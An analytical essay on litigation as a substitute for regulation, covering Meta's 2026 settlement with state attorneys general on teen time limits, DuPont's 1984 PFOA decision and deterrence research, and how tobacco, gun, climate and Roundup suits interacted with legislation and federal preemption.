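Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will monitor compliance. The auditor can question employees, examine internal documents and raw data, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the data.

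If Meta breaks the terms, the states can go back to the judge. People who are not parties to a consent judgment generally cannot enforce it, so a parent whose son gets around the night block would have to persuade an attorney general to act. The obligations expire after ten years, before a child born in 2024 turns 13.

### The clause about TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Suppose a 15-year-old spends three hours a day on Instagram. If the new limit stops her after two, she can spend the third hour on TikTok. Her total time on social media then stays the same, but Meta loses a third of the advertising it could have shown her. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app "simply move to another". The claim is self-serving but probably true of many teenagers.

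The settlement deals with this by making some of Meta's obligations depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent ones:

| Term | From the start | If rivals accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states | $1.2 billion a year | Up to $1.7 billion a year |

The rivals can meet the condition through a settlement, verified voluntary compliance, or compliance with a state or federal law. Meta's extra payments begin state by state, so each attorney general has a financial reason to sue TikTok and YouTube or to lobby for a law. Meta pays more when its rivals join, but it no longer loses teenagers to them, and they have to pay comparable sums. The tobacco settlement handled the same problem in the opposite way, by cutting the signatories' payments when they lost customers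 to companies that had not signed.

Other provisions protect Meta. If a rival gets easier terms from a state for similar claims, that state has to ease Meta's terms to match. A new app can undo the industry-wide condition if it is similar to existing apps, has at least 5 million teenage users and keeps them on it for at least 30 minutes a day over four months.

Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever come due, because the other companies were not parties to the case. The lawyers answered that several states were already suing those companies or considering laws. About a month later, in late September, TikTok agreed to time limits for teenagers in one state, Alabama, in a settlement that Agence France-Presse described as modeled on Meta's. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) also cites reports that TikTok had refused to run Meta's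 advertisements calling on it to join.

Some critics think this clause is the worst part of the deal. In Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, the law professor Matthew Lawrence calls the settlement a Trojan horse, because it steers the country toward letting the industry regulate itself and could keep out new platforms with a different business model. The worry about new platforms seems overstated, since an app with fewer than 5 million teenage users does not affect the condition. The worry about self-regulation is more serious, because Meta negotiated these rules and the states now earn money by extending them to companies that took no part in the negotiations. The AEI, a free-market think tank, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among its objections to the deal.

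### How strong are the protections?

The attorneys general present the settlement as the largest change any court has required of a social media company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said it would make the apps less dangerous for children, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice described it as a first step toward a safer industry. Advocates at Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, welcomed the time limits and age checks they had sought for years, but would have liked the trial to continue so that the public could see more of Meta's documents.

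New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won. But the deal's time limits look stricter, at two hours a day instead of roughly three, and the deal lasts twice as long.

The settlement still allows infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out. It also allows the personalized feed, which is probably the main reason teenagers stay on the apps. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but few people change their default settings. Mosseri testified that Instagram had struggled to get teenagers to choose its "Take a Break" feature. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who gave evidence for the states, compared the daily limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes.

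Another complaint is that the settlement leaves too much to parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, said that families should not have to police their children's use of a product that could have been safe to begin with. Gonzalez Rogers worried about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts. This criticism seems too harsh for the time limits, which stay on unless a parent lifts them. It is stronger for the feed, where the default is the version that Meta designed to keep teenagers scrolling. Parents will also come under pressure to lift the limits, especially if a child's friends are all online at 12:30 a.m.

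### Could the states have ordered this?

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Meta can choose to close Instagram to teenagers at midnight. A state that ordered it to do so would have to justify limiting what teenagers read and say, and courts have struck down a number of laws that tried to protect children this way. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the settlement contains speech restrictions the states could not have imposed directly.

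In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of a California law on addictive feeds stand but blocked its requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it singled out a particular kind of content. Less than a year later California obtained the same rule through a settlement. The time limits have a similar history, since Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred families from suing over the lack of them.

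The usual reply is that Meta consented. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represents families suing the platforms, told Jackson that "private parties can do what they want". This is a good answer about Meta's own rights, because companies often give up rights in settlements, but a weaker one about the rights of users, who did not consent. A 17-year-old may lose access to political news at night, and adults may have to prove their age. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that any user has a legal way to challenge the deal.

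It also matters that the other party is a state, because a government that cannot pass a law should not be able to get the same result just by threatening a large enough lawsuit. Meta agreed while facing penalties that could have run to billions of dollars. However, the states had evidence of deception strong enough to reach a jury, and Meta had the money to keep fighting.

The objection will matter more in practice for the attempt to bind Meta's rivals. If TikTok and YouTube refuse to settle, the states will need new laws, and those laws will face the constitutional test the settlement avoided. Jackson finds that courts have so far reached mixed results on state laws resembling the settlement's terms.

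### Will teenagers be better off?

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. That year, the US Surgeon General warned of serious risks, citing a study in which 12- to 15-year-olds who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety.

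That is a relative risk of about 2, the threshold that some courts use for specific causation. The apps' effect is that large only if they caused the whole difference, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

The evidence on cause and effect is better for older users. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college, compared with that of students at colleges that did not have it yet. But these were young adults using a much simpler website than today's Instagram.

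A small average effect could also hide severe harm to a minority of teenagers, who are the ones who sue. So the dispute over the average effect weakens broad claims about a generation more than it weakens an individual plaintiff's case, and it matters least to claims that Meta misled the public.

Some of the changes came before the settlement. In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts that were private by default. Congress was considering a child safety bill at the time, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

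It is too early to tell whether the settlement has reduced the time teenagers spend on the apps. The judgment is little more than three months old, and the age checks are not due until August 2027. Experience in China gives some reason to doubt that it will. In 2019 the government limited children to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. They could not tell which players were children, so they may have missed a reduction in that group. Children may also have used adults' accounts, a workaround that Meta's age checks will have to prevent.

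## Does liability that arrives decades late still deter?

By the time a company faces a serious lawsuit over a slow harm, many of the people who made the original decision may have retired. The table shows how long it took in the five cases so far to get from an early warning that the companies could hardly dismiss to the first major suit, and then to the first large settlement.

| Harm | Credible warning | First major suit | First large settlement | Warning to suit | Suit to settlement |
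|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1935 (brake-lining maker's letter) | 1969 (Clarence Borel) | 1988 (Johns-Manville trust) | 34 years | 19 years |
| Tobacco | 1964 (Surgeon General's report) | 1994 (Mississippi) | 1997 (Mississippi) | 30 years | 3 years |
| Opioids | 2007 (Purdue's first guilty plea) | 2017 (federal cases combined) | 2021 (distributors and Johnson & Johnson) | 10 years | 4 years |
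| Climate change | About 1980 (Exxon's own research) | 2004 (states against power companies) | None | 24 years | 22 years so far |
| Social media | 2021 (Frances Haugen's documents) | 2023 (states against Meta) | 2026 (Meta) | 2 years | 3 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. Smokers began suing in the 1950s, so counting from their first suits would make tobacco's figure more than forty years instead of three. But for asbestos, tobacco and opioids, most of the delay came before the suits that led to large payments.

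The shorter lags near the bottom of the table don't show that courts are getting faster, because a harm that became known in 2021 can have a settlement by now only if the case moved quickly. If the settlement takes forty years, it won't appear until 2061. The table also leaves out harms that nobody traced to a product and harms whose victims sued and lost. Companies never pay for these harms, so a company weighing a risk has to consider them too.

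To find out whether the prospect of a distant lawsuit influenced a decision, researchers need to know what the managers knew and what their alternatives cost. Companies rarely publish this information, but lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont made much of it public.

### What DuPont decided in 1984

From 1951 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, near the Ohio border. PFOA is one of the PFAS, a large family of chemicals that resist heat and water and hardly break down in nature. The plant released PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and landfills, from which it leached into wells.

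*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses DuPont's internal documents to reconstruct what the company knew and when. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical builds up in the human body. In 1981 it monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from around the area, and the samples contained PFOA.

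That May, the heads of nine DuPont business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, as the medical and legal departments favored, or to keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator, which would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They decided to carry on as before, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that the profits at stake were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, which explains why the managers did not want to stop. Their decision not to install an incinerator is harder to explain, because it would have cost only $18.8 million over its lifetime, in present value, while the pollution did at least $369 million of harm. The harm estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, and values each life lost at $3.6 million.

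DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion. In the mid-2000s it settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid EPA $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 claims from people who had fallen ill. Discounted at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, all of this was worth about $100 million when the managers met. The incinerator therefore made financial sense only if they thought the chance of having to pay was above a certain level:

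break-even chance = cost of the incinerator / present value of the payments = 18.8 / 100 ≈ 19 percent

The article sums this up by equating $1 billion in 2017 with $100 million in 1984, which overstates the value of late payments. Discounted at 9.8 percent, $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth only about $46 million in 1984. The total 1984 value reaches $100 million because DuPont paid more than $470 million around 2005, which accounts for about two-thirds of it.

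Even with the delay, a liability of $100 million would have justified an incinerator costing $18.8 million if DuPont had been certain to pay. But the delay made polluting profitable even with a fairly high chance of being caught. If every payment had come ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million, and the break-even chance of being caught would have been 7.4 percent.

High interest rates in 1984 also lowered the present value of the payments. At 5 percent, with the same inflation forecast, the payments would have been worth about $300 million. The break-even chance would have been roughly 9 percent, allowing for the higher present cost of running the incinerator until DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013.

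### Did the managers expect to escape?

Shapira and Zingales think the managers probably put the chance of having to pay below 19 percent, because DuPont's eventual liability depended on four unlikely events. First, a relative led a farming family whose cattle had died to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. Second, Bilott obtained candid emails that DuPont's lawyers had not realized would stay on company servers. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, Bilott's team spent $70 million of the class settlement on a health study that paid about 65,000 people $400 each for a blood test and an interview. An independent panel used the results to link PFOA to the six diseases. If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

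This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any event seems unlikely once someone lists each step that led to it, and the same result may have been possible in other ways. For example, 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical, and that announcement would have drawn attention to PFOA anyway.

How little companies told regulators is better evidence. In 1991 EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had kept secret. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so a manager in 1984 who expected to keep a risk secret was probably being realistic.

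It is less clear that anyone at the meeting made this calculation. DuPont described PFOA in documents as the company's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". The managers may have believed this because it was convenient, and they had not paid for research that could have corrected them. If so, the threat of liability failed in a more basic way than the calculation implies, because it did not make them find out how large the risk was.

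The article concludes that polluting "may very well have been" the best decision for DuPont's shareholders, although it was a terrible one for society. Larger penalties would probably not have helped much, it argues, since a company facing a larger penalty has more reason to hide what it knows. It favors bringing the information out sooner, for instance by rewarding employees who report pollution.

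### The water settlements and 3M's exit

DuPont's costs have kept growing. In June 2023 DuPont and two companies that had taken over parts of its business, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion to help them test for PFAS and filter it out. The same month, 3M agreed to pay water systems up to $12.5 billion, in installments until 2036. Neither settlement compensates people who fell ill.

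The extra $1.185 billion would have changed the 1984 decision very little. Discounted over 39 years at 9.8 percent, it was worth about $31 million. Even if the whole sum counts against the choice not to build the incinerator, the break-even chance falls only from 19 to about 14 percent.

The later suits may have had more influence on decisions still to come. In December 2022, with thousands of PFAS claims pending, 3M (2022) announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. The business brought in about $1.3 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what 3M agreed to pay the water systems six months later. 3M cited tightening regulation and "changing stakeholder expectations". The lawsuits probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because EPA was also preparing the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water.

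3M stopped making PFAS by its deadline, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). It still uses PFAS from other suppliers. In *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, counts thousands of 3M products that contain PFAS. Other manufacturers can take over the sales 3M has given up. When 3M stopped supplying PFOA in the early 2000s, DuPont began making its own. DuPont later switched to another PFAS, GenX, whose long-term health effects are still uncertain.

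### What research on faster harms has found

Liability can change a company's conduct quickly when the harm is easy to see. In December 1993, a St. Louis jury awarded $78 million against Domino's Pizza over a crash four years earlier. The company then dropped its thirty-minute delivery promise and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision. A California supermarket chain charged the cost of customers' falls to the store where they happened, which reduced the manager's bonus that year, whereas no one at DuPont's 1984 meeting had a bonus that depended on cancer cases in 2010.

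Statistical studies of deterrence have had less success. Most examine whether people became less careful in places that reduced liability, for example by capping damages. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) compared reviews of this research and found conclusive evidence of deterrence in only one area, the liability of company directors to their shareholders. In medical malpractice, the most studied area, one of the reviews reported that six of eight studies found no link between quality of care and caps on damages for pain and suffering.

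Studies that find no effect from caps on malpractice damages don't show that liability fails to deter. Doctors carry insurance, and many injured patients never sue, so a cap may hardly change what a doctor expects to pay. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, called the research on deterrence "maddeningly inconclusive" while praising a newer study by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black. They found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states introduced caps, as deterrence theory predicts. But *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) reports a survey that asked more than 700 law students how likely they were to take various risks. The threat of criminal punishment made a large difference to their answers, and the threat of a lawsuit did not. Managers with a legal department may respond differently, though.

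There is more evidence about how liability affects innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Liability costs at the average level raised research and development spending, relative to company size, by 15 percent. The effect was greater on product design than on manufacturing methods, which suggests that some of the money went into making products safer. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative. The study compared different companies at one time, so part of the link may exist because inventive companies sell riskier products.

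The clearest case of liability discouraging innovation also involves DuPont. It sold a polymer to Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont because it could pay. Large suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to implant makers, who bought little and exposed them to large legal risks. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that were the subject of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. In 1998 Congress exempted most suppliers of materials from these suits, and patenting recovered four to five years later. An earlier draft of the paper estimated the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year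 or more, without subtracting the harm that some of them might have done.

Suits against the manufacturers had milder effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which usually lasted about seven years, the targeted companies were about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the newer devices were less likely to be associated with deaths and serious injuries.

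Most of this research concerns harms that appear within months or a few years, because researchers can measure those. If a state caps damages in 2003, researchers can use hospital records to see within a few years whether more patients were injured. If the state makes chemical companies liable for a cancer that takes 25 years to develop, people will have moved, smoking rates will have changed and regulators will have written new rules before anyone can count the cases.

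Liability may also look less effective than it is, because withdrawn products disappear from the data at once, while any reduction in cancer would appear decades later, if at all. Only one of the reviews that van Rooij and Brownlee compare covers environmental damage, and it dates from 1992. According to Shapira and Zingales, that review found that liability did particularly little to deter companies from environmental harm. The evidence on slow harms is therefore discouraging, but it is old and sparse.

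### Pressure before a judgment

A lawsuit decades away could still influence a company now if it worries someone the company depends on. The most obvious candidate is an insurer, which can raise this year's premium to reflect a distant risk or refuse to cover a dangerous product. Asbestos is the best evidence that insurers can apply this pressure, but they excluded it only in the mid-1980s, more than ten years after Borel's widow won her case, in response to claims they had already received.

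Insurers could also require safer conduct. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell liability insurance for company directors and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered. Insurance can weaken deterrence, because the insurer pays the damages. Direct evidence that policy terms have prevented a slow harm is hard to find.

Investors react much faster than courts, but only to risks they know about. Share prices fell slightly on average after climate suits, and tobacco shares did well after the 1998 settlement. Shareholders may reasonably take news that a plant pollutes a river as a sign that the plant is profitable. Shapira and Zingales cite financial research in which companies lost little reputation for harming outsiders, compared with cheating customers or investors.

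Managers' reputations did not suffer much at DuPont either. Shapira and Zingales searched news archives from 1984 to 2015 for the executives named in the internal documents and found that the press had not blamed the people who made the decision. The only executive reporters named repeatedly was the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop using PFOA. By 2003, when the press began paying serious attention, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Charles Holliday, who led the company for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell. This is one company, but most of the people responsible for any harm with a similar delay will be equally hard to embarrass.

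Fear of disclosure can make managers settle. That fear may be why Meta settled with the states before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify, although the company also faced a possible verdict worth billions.

The same fear can make companies avoid learning about a danger or writing it down. A DuPont lawyer held workshops on what employees should not put in writing about PFOA. In 1991, when company scientists asked for money to study its effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 an internal memo went out in numbered copies that recipients had to return for shredding. These documents are unusually direct evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit can delay the discovery of a harm, and therefore the lawsuit itself.

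Keeping injury reports secret seems to help companies avoid mass lawsuits. For about twenty years, the FDA kept some reports of injuries from medical devices in a database that the public could not see. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of a mass lawsuit.

Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have made it riskier for directors to remain ignorant of harms their companies cause. Directors of these companies have a duty to monitor serious risks, and since 2019 judges have been more willing to treat missing records as a sign that a board failed to do so. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents on how the company had handled safety. Law firms now advise boards to discuss major risks and keep a record of the discussion. That could bring a slow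 harm to directors' attention while they are still in office. But the Boeing suit followed two widely publicized crashes, not a slow harm, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature restricted shareholders' access to company records.

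## Do lawsuits replace legislation, prompt it or block it?

Delaware's new limits on shareholders take back something the courts had allowed. Congress did the same in 2005 when it restricted lawsuits against gun makers, and some members now want to restrict lawsuits against oil companies. Congress added regulation for tobacco instead, but only eleven years after the states had settled with the companies. In the meantime, many of the limits on cigarette marketing came from that settlement, which Congress had never voted on.

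### Rules without a vote

A federal agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments from the public and respond to the important ones. A court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasons are poor. A settlement needs only the parties' agreement and sometimes a judge's signature. Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered Meta's agreement with the states on the day she received it, although the agreement determines when millions of teenagers can use Instagram.

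Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, objected that companies under financial pressure accept policies made with less public input and accountability than ordinary regulation. Nobody in the negotiations explicitly represents citizens, and the parties can end up setting taxes, which is a legislature's job. The tobacco settlement is the clearest example.

The political scientist Martha Derthick points out that attorneys general, rather than whole state governments, brought the states' tobacco suits. Many of them could sue without the agreement of anyone else in the state government. Mississippi's governor went to court to stop his own attorney general, and lost.

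Andrew Morriss, a law professor, told the Illinois News Bureau that regulating through lawsuits is worse than normal politics, because voters can remove lawmakers who vote for something they dislike. But voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so his complaint applies better to the private lawyers involved. It also applies to some extent to long settlements. The tobacco payments have no end date, and most of the officials who agreed to them left office years ago.

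Morriss and his coauthors also think these settlements create unhealthy alliances. *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists* (Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, 2008) starts from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Politicians can give the Baptists' reasons in public while helping both groups. With tobacco, health groups are the Baptists and cigarette companies are the bootleggers. The "televangelists" are the attorneys general and private lawyers, who talk about the public interest, seek rewards for themselves and can arrange a bigger deal than the other two groups could reach alone. Smokers, who are numerous and unorganized, pay for the deal.

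This describes the escrow laws against new cigarette companies quite well, and arguably Meta's clause about TikTok and YouTube. But Yandle and colleagues go too far in saying that the tobacco settlement made the industry a more profitable cartel. Market concentration barely changed after the settlement, and profits from US cigarette sales stayed close to their earlier average.

The same alliances form in legislatures. Regulation (2007), a policy magazine, noted that the cigarette maker Altria, which had 51 percent of the market, supported a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco, while the head of the FDA opposed it. Members of Congress at least have to vote on such a bill in public.

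### Lawyers who work for a share

More than forty attorneys general worked with private law firms on the tobacco suits, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2015). The firms worked for a contingency fee, so they would be paid only if the state won money. Margaret Little, a lawyer who opposes these arrangements, told Legal Newsline that they begin when trial lawyers pick an unpopular industry they have failed to beat in private suits, approach an attorney general, and offer to bear some or all of the costs in return for a large percentage.

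Hiring lawyers on a contingency fee lets a state take on a company that could outspend the state's own lawyers, and taxpayers lose little if the case fails. But a government lawyer should be willing to drop a weak case, or to accept less money in exchange for better terms on the company's conduct, and a lawyer on a contingency fee loses income by doing either. The fees in the tobacco cases were a small share of the payments but still came to billions of dollars.

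Viscusi's book calls for competitive bidding and more public scrutiny of the contingency fees that governments pay private lawyers. Florida has capped these fees at $50 million a case since 2010. The same year, California's Supreme Court let local governments use contingency-fee lawyers in a nuisance suit over lead paint, as long as government lawyers kept control of the case. Private firms can still suggest whom to sue under either rule.

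### What suits can add

*Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policymaking* (2008), by the law professor Timothy Lytton, lists six ways lawsuits can help regulators and legislators. They can present a problem as the failure of an institution, uncover information, put the problem on the political agenda, fill gaps in existing rules, push an industry to regulate itself, and let different places try different approaches. In *A Systems Theory of Tort Law* (2025), Lytton argues that lawsuits and regulation influence each other, so critics are wrong to treat them as alternatives.

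His main example there is lettuce and other leafy greens contaminated with dangerous bacteria. Lawsuits, together with news coverage, consumer groups and insurers, helped produce the safety standards that growers now follow. But lawsuits are less effective when an illness takes thirty years to appear. People who eat contaminated lettuce fall ill within days, and laboratories can often match the bacteria to a source.

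In *When All Else Fails*, Wagner (2006) argues more narrowly that tort suits are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers hide the information needed to judge them. This claim fits slow harms better, and much of the record supports it. It took a private lawsuit to reveal what DuPont knew about PFOA, and the opioid settlements let states enforce duties that the DEA had struggled to enforce alone.

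However, the public often doesn't see what lawsuits uncover. A Reuters analysis of the 115 biggest product liability MDLs of the previous twenty years found that judges in 55 of them had let the parties file information relevant to public health and safety under seal (Claims Journal, 2019). Governments have got more released when they made publication a condition of settling, as they did with the tobacco companies and Purdue. An injured person who needs money has less reason to insist on publication.

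The lack of public comment is easier to fix. Since 1974, the US Justice Department has had to publish the terms of any consent judgment it proposes in a civil antitrust suit and take public comments for 60 days. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. States could adopt the same procedure for their large settlements. Judges rarely reject the antitrust settlements, but a comment period would have given teenagers and civil liberties groups a chance to object to Meta's terms beforehand.

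The tobacco settlement does not seem to have replaced legislation, since states went on raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors. Even so, Lytton argues in *The Complementary Role of Tort Litigation in Regulating the Gun Industry* (2005) that judges should follow legislative trends where they can. He thinks the danger of judges making policy is greatest in mass torts, because an entire industry's liability is at stake.

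### How gun makers got immunity

New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry in late 1998. New Orleans argued that the guns were badly designed because they lacked technology to stop anyone but the owner from firing them. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors for public nuisance, seeking to recover what gun violence cost its police, fire department and public hospital. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of such suits, almost 30 local governments eventually joined in, and lawyers from the tobacco cases led the effort. Gun makers had much less money than cigarette makers, so the suits were mostly meant to obtain new rules.

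For a while it seemed possible that settlements could regulate guns without legislation. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to add locks to its guns and supervise its dealers. Gun owners boycotted the company, no other large manufacturer signed, and the agreement came to nothing. Louisiana's legislature had already passed a law to stop New Orleans from suing gun makers, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it.

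In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Supporters said that losing a single case could destroy the industry. Opponents answered that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Even so, one suit by a large city could have bankrupted a small manufacturer.

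The act has exceptions. The most important lets a suit go ahead if the company knowingly violated a state or federal law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one. Courts have disagreed about which laws count:

| Case | Law the plaintiffs relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gary, Indiana (2007) | General nuisance law | Suit could proceed |
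| New York City (2008) | General nuisance law | Barred |
| *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012) | Gun sale laws, after a dealer sold 87 handguns to a trafficker at once | Suit could proceed |
| Sandy Hook families (2019) | Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices | Suit could proceed |
| Mexico (2025) | Laws against helping gun traffickers | Barred |

Families of people killed in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting accused the rifle's maker of promoting it for killing people. The maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against gun companies because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided traffickers.

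If a plaintiff needs a state law about selling guns, a state can pass one, as New York did in 2021. Its law requires gun companies to take reasonable precautions against theft, trafficking and "straw purchasers", who buy guns for someone else. Officials and members of the public can sue companies that don't take these precautions. Ten states have such laws, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Mullenix on the States’ Public Nuisance Firearms Statutes* (2026).

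The industry's trade group challenged these laws in court for five years without success. Senator Ted Cruz, Representative Russell Fry and 75 other members of Congress asked the Supreme Court to hear the New York case, but the Court declined on June 15, 2026. Its refusal did not decide whether the laws are valid. The trade group had challenged New York's law before anyone used it, so gun makers can still argue that the 2005 act bars a particular suit.

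### The oil companies' bill

In April 2026 Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a similar shield for oil and gas companies, the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act. It would bar new climate liability suits and end pending ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Unveil Climate Liability Shield Bill for Oil, Gas* (2026). Hageman's office argues that the suits punish companies retroactively for lawfully meeting consumer demand. That is a reasonable objection to Vermont's and New York's charges for past emissions, but not an answer to the accusation that companies deceived the public.

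The bill would also override those two states' laws, making it harder for states to respond with new statutes, as New York did on guns. It had not become law when the Supreme Court heard Boulder's case in October. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that Congress has never passed a statute that preempts climate tort suits, which helps Boulder, though dealing with climate change through dozens of such suits may be poor policy.

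### Roundup and the federal label

Federal law can also preempt suits over products that an agency already regulates. Pesticides are the clearest recent case. The EPA reviews a pesticide's risks and approves its label before anyone can sell it, and federal law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued its maker, Monsanto, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label had no cancer warning. Monsanto says glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, does not cause cancer, and the EPA agrees, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015.

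Monsanto argued that the jury had in effect required a warning that EPA did not. But the federal pesticide law prohibits labels that leave out necessary warnings, a charge under which EPA's approval is no defense. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed state suits that enforce the same duty as federal law. Courts disagreed about how this applied to Roundup. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026) lists two federal appeals courts and courts in Oregon and California that had let such claims proceed.

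On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto 7–2. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that EPA's decision to approve the label without a cancer warning is a federal requirement, which state tort suits cannot change. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch dissented. Ebner (2026), in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, welcomes the decision as the end of all unresolved failure-to-warn suits over Roundup. Some claims that the product's design is defective may survive because they do not depend on the label. Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which have similar federal rules.

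A single national label has advantages over one that changes with each jury, but the ruling leaves the warning up to an agency that may be slow to notice new evidence. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, written by opponents of preemption, cites a medical journal article's finding that the FDA often changes drug labels several years after the evidence emerges. Such delays matter most for slow harms, because the EPA may approve a label decades before the cancers appear.

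The suits had already changed the product. Monsanto's owner, Bayer, agreed in 2020 to pay more than $10 billion over Roundup, and later replaced glyphosate in the versions it sells to American home gardeners. Bayer said it made the change only to reduce the risk of lawsuits. If glyphosate causes cancer, the suits protected people whom EPA had not, but if it doesn't, they made a company drop a safe ingredient.

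### When Congress has stepped in

Congress has been most willing to protect companies from lawsuits when people feared losing a product. In 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines, it sent most vaccine injury claims to a no-fault fund, which gave families of injured children another way to collect money. Its 1998 exemption for suppliers of implant materials was also meant to keep products available. Gun makers had less evidence of a shortage, but they had millions of customers who would vote on the issue. The 2005 law protecting gun makers gave shooting victims nothing in exchange for the suits it barred.

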